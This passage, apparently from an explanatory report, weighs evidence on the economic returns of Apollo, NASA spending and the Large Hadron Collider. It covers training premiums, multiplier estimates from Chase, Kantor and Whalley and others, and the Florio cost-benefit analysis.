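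Without Apollo, chip makers would still have had the Minuteman orders, but they would have sold far fewer chips in 1963, and prices would probably have fallen more slowly for a year or two. Without Minuteman, Apollo would have supported early production, but its orders were too small to sustain rapid growth for long. Without either program, the industry's growth might have been delayed by several years. Commercial computer makers would eventually have wanted chips for smaller, faster machines, but someone would still have had to buy the early chips, which were unreliable and cost $50 each.

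Apollo deserves a lot of credit if it made cheap chips available even one year earlier, because so many industries came to depend on them. But the same is true of Minuteman, so anyone who uses this example to defend space exploration has to accept that a nuclear missile programme produced much the same by-product.

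## Trained scientists and engineers as a by-product

Most of what a supplier learns from a difficult contract stays with its engineers, who can take it to another employer. Laboratories also train their own staff and students, and many people who study the economics of research regard these trained people as the most valuable by-product of large physics and space programmes. Florio and colleagues count training as the largest single benefit in their cost-benefit analysis of the LHC. Anyone can read a published result, but using it often requires experience of similar work.

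*Spin-Off from Basic Science* (1981), by John Irvine and Ben Martin, uses British radio astronomy as its example and names training as one of the two main economic effects of basic research, alongside technological spinoffs. Radio astronomy is a good test because hardly any company needs to know about distant galaxies, so a company that hires a former radio astronomer must want something else, such as experience in picking a faint signal out of noise. Tiziano Camporesi, a CERN physicist, made the same argument in 2001 about students from the LHC's predecessor. He wrote that companies could not be hiring them for their knowledge of the laws of nature, so they must want the skills.

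### How many leave, and where they go

Most people who earn a doctorate in particle physics probably leave the field eventually, because it has too few permanent posts. If a professor supervises ten doctoral students over a career and the number of professorships stays the same, only one of the ten can replace the professor.

CERN's largest careers survey seems to contradict the claim that particle physics trains many people for work in other fields. *Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience at CERN* (Bianchin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2019) reports 2,692 answers, 72% of them from people still working in high-energy physics. But the team sent the questionnaire mainly through the experiments' current mailing lists, which made it harder to reach people who had left. Only 20 to 30% of the people targeted replied, and according to the report they do not represent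 everyone who has worked at CERN. About 60% of those still in the field were students, postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) or other temporary staff, who did not yet know whether they could stay.

Of the 757 who had left, 58% worked in the private sector and 28% in the public sector, while 5% were unemployed. Information technology and academia were the most common fields, so some had stayed in universities. Typical jobs were software engineer, analyst, manager and consultant. CERN Courier's *Assessing CERN's impact on careers* (2019) reports that 70% thought CERN had helped them find work outside the field, though they did not find its services and networks very useful for this.

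Many of those who left physics had not wanted to. The most common reason, which 43% gave, was that the path to a permanent job was too insecure, and 24% had tried and failed to find a permanent post. Another 34% had been satisfied but wanted to try something else. Many of these people therefore entered the wider economy only because they could not get a secure permanent job in physics, and some entered it years later than if they had gone straight into industry.

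How many people leave research also depends on the career stage at which they are counted. IRAM, a European radio astronomy institute, says that more than 80% of its former postdocs were still in research in January 2024. But these people had already chosen to stay in research after their doctorates, when many others leave.

### What the skills are worth in pay

Economists usually value training by how much it raises a person's pay. Florio and colleagues asked 384 current and former LHC students and postdocs how much more they expected to earn, or thought they earned, because of the LHC. Those who already had jobs put the difference at 9.3% on average. The researchers added about 2.5 percentage points because some former students had moved into better-paid sectors. They applied the total, 11.8%, to an estimated 36,800 young researchers from 1993 to 2025, over 40-year careers.

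Camporesi, Catalano and colleagues (2016), in *A "LHC Premium" for Early Career Researchers?*, analysed 318 of the same questionnaires in more detail, and published the work the following year as *Experiential learning in high energy physics* (2017). They report a premium of 5 to 12%, but this does not confirm the earlier result because it measures something different. Respondents chose one of five brackets for the salary they expected at the end of their careers, and the researchers estimated how each extra month at the LHC changed the chance of choosing each bracket. An extra month raised the chance of choosing the top bracket, above €60,000, by 0.27 percentage points. Over the average stay of 44 months, that adds up to about 12 percentage points, which matches the top of the reported range.

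The 12% is a rise of 12 percentage points in the chance of expecting to earn more than €60,000, not a 12% higher salary. The difference in expected salary could be small or large, depending on what people would otherwise have expected and how far above €60,000 they hoped to go. Most respondents chose the top bracket, which has no upper limit.

The 5% at the bottom of the range probably comes from a sign error. It is based on the €50,000–60,000 bracket, where each extra month supposedly raised the chance of choosing it by 0.125 points. Everyone chose exactly one bracket, so the changes across the five brackets must add up to zero, but as printed they add up to 0.25. They add up to zero if the 0.125 is a decrease. Longer stays therefore apparently made people less likely to choose that bracket, because more of them expected to reach the one above.

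Catalano, Giffoni and Morretta, in *Human and social capital accumulation within Research Infrastructures*, repeated the exercise with 438 people from CERN's alumni network and elsewhere at the laboratory. They found a premium of 5 to 11%, but used the same method, and their figures have the same problem with the sign. Their direct question about how salaries compared with those of peers who had not been at CERN is more informative. Of the respondents, 34% expected no difference, 29% expected to earn up to 10% more, 25% expected 11 to 30% more and 12% expected a larger gain.

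They also surveyed 322 team leaders, senior scientists who had supervised students at CERN and often elsewhere. More than half thought a premium of 5 to 12% was reasonable, 31% expected a larger one and 3% a smaller one. Their opinions are useful because they knew both kinds of student. But the survey asked whether the earlier estimate was reliable, and people who see a number before they answer tend to stay close to it.

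### Would they have earned more anyway?

CERN attracts able students and selects among them, and able people tend to earn more wherever they train. Catalano and colleagues concede that this could explain part of the premium, and recommend comparing CERN's researchers with similar people who did not go there. Nobody seems to have done this for the LHC.

The questionnaire may even have encouraged the problem by suggesting that current students compare their future salary with that of someone the experiments had not accepted. Anyone who did so would probably have included in their estimate the effect of the difference in ability that led to one being accepted over the other.

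Research on American universities is a reason to take selection seriously. The economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger compared students who had been accepted and rejected by similar colleges. Those who went to a more selective college earned about the same as those who chose a less selective one, although students from poor families did earn more.

Suppose that a typical physicist earns €50,000 a year and a former LHC student earns 11.8% more, or €55,900. The benefit of LHC training depends on what the student would have earned without it. The table starts from the €5.5 billion benefit that Florio and colleagues estimate for all trainees, about €150,000 each after discounting, and reduces it in proportion to the salary gain. The second and third salaries in the first column are invented.

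| What the student would have earned without the LHC | Gain per year | Benefit for all trainees |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000, like a typical physicist | €5,900 | €5.5 billion |
| €53,000, because of greater ability | €2,900 | €2.7 billion |
| €54,500, because of greater ability and good training elsewhere | €1,400 | €1.3 billion |

The first row is Florio and colleagues' estimate. In the second row, ability explains about half the pay gap, which halves the benefit. The third row also allows for what a good student would have learned elsewhere without LHC training. These reductions are large enough to affect whether the LHC's benefits exceed its costs.

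A higher salary can also benefit the student without benefiting anyone else. A company may pay more for someone with CERN on their CV because it takes this as a sign of ability, even if the student is no more productive than before. Camporesi and colleagues argue that the premium reflects more than reputation because it grows with the length of stay. This is some evidence of learning, but laboratories also tend to keep their best people longest.

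Florio and colleagues assumed that about 60% of the trainees, excluding technical students, would work in research or universities. A physicist who wins a permanent post in those sectors because of time at CERN has usually beaten another qualified physicist to it, so the other candidate's loss largely offsets the gain.

### Competition for scarce researchers

A large programme needs researchers before it can train anyone, and it may have to take them from other work. Goolsbee (1998) points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes to salaries. Because training a scientist takes years, a sudden increase in government spending attracts few new scientists at first, and much of the money goes into higher pay for existing ones.

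Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared US federal research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994. More spending raised pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) also reports gains for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This contrast makes it less likely that wages rose only because the economy was doing well.

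Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government policy produces could be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government contracts also have to pay more for the same scientists and engineers, so they may do less research of their own.

His results apply more to Apollo than to CERN. Military projects took at least half of federal research spending during the Cold War, and Apollo was also large enough to affect the market for engineers. The programme lasted barely a decade, so most of its workers must have trained before they joined. Some of the skilled people it appeared to supply to the economy had therefore been drawn from the economy in the first place. The LHC relies heavily on students and postdocs from universities around the world, and probably has little effect on the salaries software companies have to pay.

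Higher pay can attract more students into science over time, as Goolsbee acknowledged, though he thought raising everyone's salary was a roundabout way to do it. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, give some support to the idea that research funding has longer-term benefits. They studied large changes in funding at five federal agencies since the Second World War and found that more non-defence research raised innovation and, in the long run, business productivity. That would be unlikely if the money had only raised salaries.

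### Did Apollo inspire a generation?

Supporters of space exploration also claim that Apollo inspired a generation of children to become scientists and engineers, including many who never worked for NASA. American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 1960 and about 18,000 in 1970, an increase that at first sight seems to support this claim.

But much of this growth came too early for Apollo to have caused it. The number of doctorates in all fields hardly changed in the mid-1950s and then started rising, reaching about 10,400 in 1961, the year President Kennedy proposed going to the Moon. By 1965 it was above 16,000. A doctorate usually takes at least five years, so most people who received one in 1965 had started graduate school, or were about to, when Kennedy made his speech. A child who was ten at the time of the first landing in 1969 would have finished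 a doctorate in the late 1980s.

Doctorates outside science and engineering also more than tripled in the 1960s, and few people think the Moon landings inspired a generation of historians.

The National Defense Education Act is a better explanation for the early growth. Congress passed it in 1958 in response to Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched less than a year earlier. The act offered students low-interest loans and paid for graduate fellowships, up to 1,500 a year at first, in the humanities as well as the sciences. Fellows who started in 1959 would have been finishing around 1963, when the number of doctorates was rising quickly. Universities were also expanding and needed teachers, and until 1968 graduate students could usually defer military service.

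NASA also paid for doctorates directly. Its Sustaining University Program, which began in 1962, supported several thousand graduate students before NASA wound it down at the end of the decade. Its target of about 1,000 new doctorates a year was equal to about one in eighteen of the science and engineering doctorates awarded in 1970, and some of its students would have found other funding. The grants probably added to the number of scientists, but they did so by paying students, as the 1958 act did.

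Fellowships increase the supply of scientists, while a Moon programme mostly increases demand for them. The economist Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) that American policy had concentrated on demand without checking whether universities would respond by training more people. Apollo increased both supply and demand, but spent far more on contracts than on fellowships.

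Physics doctorates peaked at about 1,500 a year around 1970 and fell by more than a third over the next decade, as jobs in universities and the aerospace industry became scarce. American citizens earned fewer physics doctorates in the late 1980s than around 1970, even though children of the Apollo years were by then old enough to earn them. Apollo may still have inspired some of those children, since there might have been even fewer doctorates without it, and an inspired child might have become an engineer or programmer without taking a doctorate. But the availability of jobs and fellowships seems to have had much more effect on the number of doctorates.

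Many scientists say that the Moon landings led them into science. Surveys such as Space Awareness' *Space scientist survey report*, which asked space scientists about their interest in space and when it began, can collect such memories. But they leave out people who loved rockets as children and chose other careers, and they can't show what the scientists would have done without Apollo. A curious child in 1969 might have been drawn to science by computers, medicine or a good teacher instead.

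A better study would compare similar children who had more or less contact with the space programme, for example because some lived near a NASA centre or got television earlier, and track which careers they entered. No such study seems to exist for Apollo. Apollo plausibly encouraged some children to study science, but nobody knows how many.

### Would other research train people as well?

Particle physics is unlikely to be the only field that can teach programming, electronics and data analysis. The Scientist's *Earnings for New PhDs* reports on 3,197 people who received doctorates from eight Midwestern universities between 2009 and 2011. Engineers earned the most, about $65,000 on average, followed closely by mathematicians and computer scientists. Most other scientists earned around $50,000 or a little less. The differences probably reflect employer demand, and partly who chose each subject,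 but students could enter the highest-paid fields without working on particle physics or space exploration.

Catalano and colleagues estimated that each year of doctoral study raises pay by about 4% in continental Europe and 8% in the United States, and concluded that a period at CERN raises it by about as much as one such year. But the average stay in their sample was 3.7 years, so if time at CERN replaced ordinary doctoral study, it would raise pay less per year. The benefit of CERN would be larger if its premium came on top of the return to a doctorate, which many of the respondents were taking anyway, but there was no comparison group to test this.

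The experience most likely to set particle physics training apart is cooperating with thousands of people who have no common employer. When Bianchin and colleagues asked people who had left physics which CERN skills mattered in their current jobs, 459 named working in an international team and 465 named programming. Few 25-year-olds get to work in such large collaborations elsewhere, although large projects in genetics and climate science now offer something similar.

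Physics may also lead people to learn technical skills they would not have learned for their own sake. A student who wants to know what the universe is made of may spend five years learning statistics and programming, then use them in a job at a bank or hospital. If that student would otherwise have studied something less useful to employers, the difference is a benefit of the collider. But 83% of Catalano and colleagues' respondents had a background in physics, and most had presumably chosen the subject before they reached CERN, so their realistic alternative was usually another physics laboratory.

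## Estimates of what NASA returned to the whole economy

Surveys of suppliers and former students each measure only one way that research affects the economy. Since the early 1970s, economists, several of them working for NASA, have instead tried to estimate the effect of space spending on total national output. Their work is the source of claims that every dollar spent on NASA returns seven dollars, fourteen dollars or some other amount. The 2015 predecessor of the know.space review covered 57 papers that calculated a rate of return on public space spending.

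These estimates often mix two effects. When NASA orders a rocket, the company that builds it hires people, who spend their wages in local shops. Economists measure this with the fiscal multiplier, the extra output produced for each extra dollar the government spends. An order for a road or a submarine would have a multiplier too. The second effect is a productivity spillover, a rise in what other firms produce from the same inputs because they learned from the funded work. Spinoff arguments depend on this spillover, which can last long after the rocket has flown.

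### Seven dollars and fourteen dollars

The figure of seven comes from a 1971 study for NASA by the Midwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Kansas City. Its economists estimated how much of American growth came from technological progress, compared this with the country's spending on research and development (R&D), and concluded that a dollar of R&D returned about seven dollars over the next 18 years. On that basis, the $25 billion spent on civilian space R&D from 1959 to 1969 would return $181 billion by 1987. But they had measured the return on American R&D in general and assumed that NASA's was as productive as the rest, so their result contains almost no evidence about NASA in particular.

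Chase Econometrics, a forecasting firm that NASA also hired, tried to measure NASA's effect separately. In *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (Evans, 1976), Michael Evans began with a production function, an equation that relates the economy's output to the labour and capital that go into it. Rearranged, it gives the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain:

γ = x − αl − (1 − α)k

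Here x, l and k are the yearly growth rates of full-capacity output, the labour force and the capital stock, and α is labour's share of output. If full-capacity output grows by 4% a year, labour by 1% and capital by 4%, and labour's share is 0.7, then γ is 4 − (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 4), or 2.1%, which economists attribute to technological progress.

Evans then looked for what made γ rise and fall between 1960 and 1974. His final equation was:

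γ = −1.81 + 0.426N + 0.074R + 0.031I − 0.157U

N is NASA's R&D spending as a share of gross national product (GNP, roughly the country's total output), averaged over earlier years with the most weight on spending five years before. R is all other R&D spending, averaged in the same way. I measures the mix of high-technology and low-technology industries. U measures how close the economy was to full capacity, at which shortages slow productivity growth. The coefficients on N and R imply that a dollar of NASA's R&D raised productivity nearly six times as much as a dollar of other R&D.

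From this Evans worked out the effect of NASA spending one extra dollar in 1975 and then returning to its old budget. Output would stay the same until 1979, when it would be 26 cents higher. The gain would reach 96 cents in 1980 and $4.26 in 1984, then stay at $4.26 a year forever. Evans put the rate of return at 43%, which is about the annual interest a bank account would have to pay to match these gains. When he dropped the assumption that the gains last forever, the rate fell only to 38%, because distant years count for little at such high rates.

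He also used Chase's model of the whole economy to simulate an extra $1 billion a year (in 1958 dollars) from 1975 to 1984. In the model, higher productivity reduces the labour needed for each product, so prices rise more slowly, wages buy more, and firms expand to meet the demand. By 1984, simulated GNP was $23 billion (about 2%) higher, consumer prices were 2% lower, and there were 800,000 more jobs.

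The study therefore supports several very different ratios of output to spending. The first and third in this table add up Evans's yearly figures.

| Dollars of output per dollar spent | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|
| 3.4 | Extra output from productivity alone, 1975 to 1984, with ten years of extra spending |
| 4.26 | Extra output every year from 1984 on, with one dollar spent once in 1975 |
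| 8.4 | All extra output in the simulation, 1975 to 1984, with ten years of extra spending |
| 14 | Extra output from productivity alone in 1984, with one year of extra spending |
| 23 | All extra output in the simulation in 1984, with one year of extra spending |

The popular figure of fourteen probably comes from the fourth row. It compares the output of a single year with the spending of a single year, although by then NASA would have spent the extra billion ten times. (On the other hand, the ratios that stop in 1984 leave out later gains.)

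### The General Accounting Office's objection

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the study in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977). GAO noted that $21 billion of the $23 billion came from improved technology and productivity, and the rest from the ordinary effects of government spending. It considered the work useful as exploratory research, but concluded that Chase "did not prove convincingly" that the benefits were as large as stated.

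They had good reason to be cautious, because nearly the whole result depends on the number 0.426. Evans estimated it from 15 yearly observations while also estimating four other numbers and choosing how to spread the effect over time. NASA's budget rose steeply once in those years, to a peak in the mid-1960s, and then fell, so anything else that raised productivity in the 1960s and faded by 1974 could have looked like an effect of NASA. Military electronics is an obvious candidate, since the Air Force was buying chips for Minuteman missiles in the same years as Apollo.

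Evans anticipated some of the criticism by running sixty versions of the equation, including one that combined all the changes his critics had suggested. NASA's coefficient stayed similar, so the result did not depend on one lucky choice of variables. But all sixty versions use data from the same short period, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

The coefficient is also suspiciously large. Other R&D included work by chemical, drug and computer companies, which were trying to make products people would buy. NASA's engineers might have produced more useful knowledge per dollar than those companies, but the equation does not explain why they would have produced nearly six times as much.

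Evans's short-run results got less attention and are easier to believe. He estimated that if the government had moved $1 billion from other federal programmes to NASA, real GNP in 1975 would have been the same and manufacturing would have had about 20,000 more jobs.

### Why NASA's economic impact reports measure something else

NASA now publishes a different kind of figure, its economic impact in a single fiscal year. For fiscal 2021, this was more than $71.2 billion in total economic output, more than 339,600 jobs and almost $7.7 billion in federal, state and local taxes, according to AVweb's *NASA Publishes Second Economic Impact Report*. A research centre at the University of Illinois Chicago did that analysis and another for fiscal 2023, which NASA published in October 2024 as its *Economic Impact Study*.

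Studies of this type usually follow money from firm to firm. Suppose NASA buys an engine for $100 million. The engine maker buys $40 million of metal parts, and the parts maker buys $15 million of steel. Together, the three companies have sold $155 million of goods, but NASA has received one engine worth $100 million. The researchers then add what employees along the chain spend on rent, food and cars. The total counts the steel three times, once as steel, once inside the parts and once inside the engine. Like the utility ratios for CERN's suppliers, it measures sales rather than gains.

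Other uses of NASA's budget would also have generated economic output. If the government had bought ship engines instead, a similar chain of suppliers would have sold similar amounts, and if it had left the money with taxpayers, they would have spent much of it. So although the $71.2 billion is about three times NASA's budget of roughly $23 billion for that year, it doesn't show that each dollar returned three. *NASA Reports $71.2B Economic Output From FY 2021 Agency Programs* (Bennet, 2022), an article in a trade publication, comes close to claiming such a return when it states that NASA's investments "contributed over $71.2 billion to the economy". The $7.7 billion in tax revenue is only about a third of what NASA cost.

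These reports are useful to a member of Congress who wants to know how many jobs in a state depend on NASA, but they don't estimate what anyone learned. A space programme that rebuilt the same rocket every year and produced no new knowledge could have an equally large economic impact by this measure.

### Kantor and Whalley on the space race

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), published in the American Economic Review, is the most careful attempt to find spillovers from Apollo-era spending.

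A simple comparison of places that won NASA contracts with places that did not cannot isolate NASA's effect on growth. NASA was in a hurry to beat the Soviet Union, so it looked for companies that were already good at what it needed. Those companies might have grown quickly without NASA, perhaps because they worked in promising fields.

Kantor and Whalley got around this with declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. Soviet engineers also had to get into space, but they chose technologies that suited Soviet strengths, not American ones. Kantor and Whalley searched for technical terms from the reports in American patents granted before 1958, the year NASA was founded. They then scored each industry in each county by how close its inventors had already been to space technology. Some of the highest-scoring patents dealt with orbital devices and pop-up fins.

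The data in the draft, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), cover 19 manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Two of the industries, transportation equipment (which includes aircraft) and electronics, received 89% of what NASA paid to manufacturing contractors. The study simultaneously compares the years before 1958 with those after, high-scoring counties with low-scoring ones, and the two space industries with the other 17. If electronics grew faster after 1958 in high-scoring counties, and the other industries in those counties did not, NASA's money is the likely reason.

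High-scoring places received much more of NASA's money once the space race began. Their space industries had grown no faster than others before 1958, which makes it less likely that their later growth merely continued an earlier trend. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, capital and value added (a firm's sales minus what it pays for materials) then rose by 35 to 50% relative to places and industries without the same head start.

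The companies produced more because they had more workers and machines, but their productivity did not rise. The draft's estimate of the effect on output from the same inputs is slightly below zero, and allowing for statistical error, a gain of more than about 4% is unlikely. The researchers also found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Some benefit should have appeared there if knowledge had spread from NASA's contractors through suppliers, lunchtime conversations and engineers changing jobs. If firms had needed time to put new ideas to use, the effects should also have grown over time, but they were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s.

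Military spending might have distorted the comparison, since the same counties often had missile work. Kantor and Whalley controlled for military patents, military spending and the number of scientists with defence funding, and their estimates hardly changed. They concede that patent records from the period probably miss a lot of military research. If some of the 35 to 50% growth was due to the Air Force, NASA's effect would be smaller still.

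### From 1.6 to 0.3

Kantor and Whalley lowered their estimate of the fiscal multiplier from 1.6 in their 2023 draft to about 0.3 in the published article. The draft's estimate was the same during the space race and afterwards, and they considered it similar to the usual figure for local government spending, which they gave as 1.8. Florida State University (2026) compares the published estimate with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The abstract's description of the space race's economic effects also changed, from "meaningful" to "only modest".

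The two economists give the new figure in the highlights of their interview without mentioning the old one. The draft shows how sensitive the figure was to the method. They had estimated the rise in value added, but then scaled it up to total output, which made the multiplier larger because output includes the materials that firms bought from others. A rougher calculation skips the scaling. The average industry in a county had value added of $72 million in 1958, and the space race raised it by 0.35 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, or about $25 million. Dividing by the extra $80 million that NASA spent gives 0.3, which matches the new figure. That may be a coincidence, because the draft used an average over all the years in the data rather than 1958 alone.

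A multiplier of 0.3 is surprisingly low. If a company builds $1 million of equipment for NASA on top of its usual business, local output should rise by $1 million minus whatever the company buys from other places. For output to rise by only $300,000, the company must have turned down other work, hired people away from other firms, or subcontracted much of the work to firms elsewhere. The draft contains evidence that inventors moved to counties with space work, which would have reduced research in the places they left. This fits with Austan Goolsbee's finding that federal research spending mostly raised the pay of scientists who were already working.

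If subcontractors elsewhere did much of the work, the local figure would be too low for the country as a whole. Any local estimate also calls for caution because, as *Local Aggregate Fiscal Policy Multipliers* points out, people who earn more in one state buy more goods from another. Kantor and Whalley tested for such effects in the draft by calculating how exposed each county was to space spending in other counties it could trade with. They found that this exposure made almost no difference.

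The draft also estimated a 77% rate of return for the space race years, far higher than Chase's 43%. This seems odd given the finding of no measurable learning among contractors. The calculation counted the contractors' extra output as the benefit without subtracting what their new workers and machines would have produced elsewhere. With a multiplier of 0.3 that never grows, the same calculation would probably give a negative return, because each dollar would bring back only 30 cents.

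The change matters less for the spinoff argument than it seems, because the 1.6 estimate was never evidence of spinoffs. Kantor and Whalley said in 2023 that NASA's multiplier was no better than that of other spending and that they could find no productivity gain. They still find no productivity gain, but they now say NASA's multiplier is worse than that of other spending.

### What the comparison of counties leaves out

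Kantor and Whalley measured only part of NASA and only part of the economy. They left out NASA's own research centres and the universities it funded, which probably did more of the basic research. In 1965 contractors employed about 90% of the people working on NASA's programmes, and universities 1.7%. But the small share of staff outside the contractors could have produced a large share of the ideas, and Kantor thinks funding for fundamental science is more likely to have spillovers than funding for a specific engineering feat.

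They also studied only manufacturing, which leaves out benefits to other industries, such as the help weather satellites give farmers and airlines and communications satellites give broadcasters. The researchers expected effects outside manufacturing to be small, based on the history and the technologies NASA worked on, but they did not measure them. They did not measure benefits in other countries either.

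Their measure of productivity uses revenue, so it can also miss gains that go to customers. If a manufacturer learns to make a component for half the cost and competition forces it to halve the price, its revenue can stay the same while its customers gain a great deal. This is a serious problem for measuring productivity in the electronics industry, because chip prices fell steeply in the 1960s.

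The biggest limitation is that Kantor and Whalley looked for differences between places, so they would miss a benefit that reached every place equally. Computer makers in Massachusetts and Minnesota, for example, could buy cheap chips whether or not their county had worked for NASA. The comparison would miss even the 2% gain in national productivity that Evans predicted if it was spread evenly. Kantor and Whalley also compared industries at the national level, and again found that NASA-related industries became larger but not more productive than others. This partly answers the objection, but as they acknowledge, it is a weaker test, and it would also miss a gain that all industries shared.

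Their finding does count strongly against one version of the spinoff argument, in which a big mission turns the surrounding region into a centre of innovation. It also fits a survey published in 1972, in which space scientists described NASA's role in developing technology as mostly incremental. Kantor similarly says that the space race "just sped up the development" of existing ideas. But a programme still deserves credit for a technology that would have arrived later without it.

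### Corrado and colleagues on spillovers across the economy

Economists who study national data have reached more favourable conclusions. *Space exploration and economic growth* (Corrado et al., 2023) acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the widespread belief that the space race made America richer. The article introduces a collection of research that includes a study that tries to provide some. The study treats American space missions from the 1960s to the present as part of an economy in which technology developed for space can affect other industries.

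In a later paper, Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo separate the effects more finely. The direct effects are technologies for use in space, such as satellites and launch vehicles. The spillovers are space-industry inventions that other industries use. They also distinguish the temporary boost to jobs and incomes from the lasting effect on technology. They trace citations from later patents to space patents and find that spillovers peaked between the late 1960s and the early 1980s.

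The timing is plausible because NASA's budget peaked in 1966 and ideas take years to move from a laboratory into products. Kantor and Whalley found a similar delay in their draft, where NASA's contribution to patents in the high-scoring places was nearly twice as large after the space race as during it. The two teams may therefore be studying the same ideas. Kantor and Whalley found that the ideas did not make local manufacturers measurably more productive, while Corrado and colleagues found that later inventors cited them.

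A citation is weak evidence of value, however. An inventor, a lawyer or a patent examiner may cite an earlier patent because it is related, even if it contributed nothing. A citation also doesn't show whether the later invention would have appeared anyway. Like an entry in NASA's *Spinoff*, it shows a connection but not how much the earlier work contributed.

The estimates also depend on what counts as a space technology. Corrado and colleagues give solar cells and memory foam as examples of spillovers from the space industry. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, four years before NASA existed, and satellites became an important early use for solar cells. Memory foam came from aeronautics, and GPS, which they also mention, came from the military. A study of space activity can reasonably include military satellites, but its result is then not a return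 on NASA's budget.

### Fieldhouse and Mertens on public research in general

The highest recent estimates concern public research as a whole. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) puts the return at 140 to 210%, according to *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours public spending on technology. That is more than three times Chase's figure for NASA, though economists calculate such rates in several ways.

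Because they studied five agencies, Fieldhouse and Mertens had many budget rises and falls to work with, while Chase had only one. When Congress changes a budget for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, a later change in productivity is more likely to be an effect of the budget change.

NASA is one of their five agencies, and in the mid-1960s it accounted for well over half of federal non-defence R&D. NASA's supporters can therefore reasonably argue that if non-defence research had a large return overall, some of that return probably came from NASA.

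The 140% estimate is an average over very different kinds of work, because the same category includes the National Institutes of Health, which pays for medical research, and the National Science Foundation, which mostly funds universities. The average could be 140% even if the return was enormous on medical research and poor on Moon rockets. The findings of Fieldhouse and Mertens and those of Kantor and Whalley could even both be right about NASA, if its contracts with manufacturers produced little knowledge that the rest of the economy could use and its scientists and university grants produced a lot.

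### One advance through four methods

Suppose that Apollo's orders really did make cheap integrated circuits available a year early. Each method would treat this differently.

A study of economic impact would count what NASA paid for the chips and what the chip makers paid their suppliers, and its result would be the same if the chip makers had learned nothing. Kantor and Whalley would detect the chip makers' expansion but miss most of the benefit to computer companies, which bought the cheaper chips regardless of their own location. They might even record the fall in prices as a fall in productivity.

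National data would include the benefit to every buyer, but also the effects of Minuteman, the new universities, the expansion of world trade and everything else that happened in the 1960s. To separate NASA's contribution, economists have to rely on the timing of its spending, as Evans did, or on many budget changes at several agencies, as Fieldhouse and Mertens did. A single agency's budget varies too little to give a convincing estimate, and an estimate based on several agencies is no longer specific to NASA. Patent citations could show which chip designs later inventors built on, in any industry or county, but not what those designs were worth in dollars.

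Comparing places therefore tends to miss benefits that spread widely, while national comparisons tend to credit NASA with benefits that came from elsewhere. The true return probably lies between Kantor and Whalley's thirty cents and Chase's fourteen dollars. The evidence is better for the lower end, because Kantor and Whalley's study could have detected large local gains and did not. Nobody has produced equally good evidence of large gains to the country as a whole.

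Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that cutting non-defence research could harm growth more than past budget cuts, which fell mainly on defence research. That is a reason to worry about a smaller NASA, but more for some of its activities than others. If Kantor is right that spillovers come mainly from fundamental knowledge, the White House's 2027 request prioritises the wrong activities for growth, because it favours exploration, the activity closest to the contracts that he and Whalley studied.

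## Cost-benefit analyses of the Large Hadron Collider and its successors

A cost-benefit analysis starts from the project instead of looking for one agency's effect in national statistics. Analysts list who gains or loses from the project, put a money value on each gain and loss, and add them up. Governments have long judged railways and power stations this way, but rarely basic research, because nobody can forecast what a discovery will be worth.

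Massimo Florio, an economist at the University of Milan, did a cost-benefit analysis of the LHC with the physicist Stefano Forte and Emanuela Sirtori of the consultancy CSIL. They considered the LHC a hard test of the method because it is very large, runs for decades and studies physics with no predictable economic use. They interviewed more than 1,500 people, obtained CERN's internal spending data and published their result in 2016.

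### The formula

NPV = Σ [(SC + TE + HC + CU) − (K + LS + LO + O)] / (1 + r)^t + EXV

NPV is the net present value. The sum runs over the years from 1993, when work on the LHC began, to 2025, and longer for some items. The first bracket holds each year's benefits, which are scientific publications (SC), technological spillovers (TE), training, or "human capital" (HC), and cultural benefits to the public (CU). The second holds each year's costs, which are capital (K), scientists' labour (LS), other staff (LO) and operations (O). The last term, EXV, is the existence value, which is what the public would pay for the knowledge itself, apart from any practical use.

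Dividing by (1 + r)^t, with r set at 3%, converts each year's money into its value in 2013. A benefit of €1,000 in 2033 counts as €554, and €1,000 spent in 1993 counts as €1,806. A project passes the test if its net present value is above zero.

Physics papers have no market price, so the team valued each one at what it cost to write, which is mainly its authors' salaries. The value of the LHC's own papers therefore equals the scientists' pay. The two cancel out, and neither appears in the totals. This spared the team from tracing the salaries of about 10,000 scientists, but it also means that the result hardly depends on how good the papers were.

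The formula also leaves out practical uses of the LHC's discoveries. The team's general model has a term for them, called the quasi-option value, but the team set it to zero because nobody can estimate even the probability of such uses. Peter Higgs published his theory in 1964, physicists confirmed it in 2012, and no one knows whether an application will ever follow. Satellite navigation now relies on Einstein's theories of relativity, but nobody could have estimated the value of that use in 1916.

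Florio and colleagues consider zero cautious because they assume the true value cannot be negative. This seems reasonable for the Higgs boson, but it would have been a bad assumption about nuclear fission in 1938. Using zero also means that the calculation tests whether the LHC's by-products and the public's curiosity are together worth its cost.

### Where the benefits come from

The team put the LHC's cost at €13.5 billion, not counting scientists' pay, and its benefits at €16.4 billion. That gives a net present value of about €2.9 billion, or about €1.20 in benefits for each euro spent.

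| Benefit | Value (€ billion) | Share of the cost it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training of students and postdocs | 5.5 | 41% |
| Technological spillovers | 5.3 | 39% |
| Public's willingness to pay for discovery | 3.2 | 24% |
| Visits, media coverage and websites | 2.1 | 16% |
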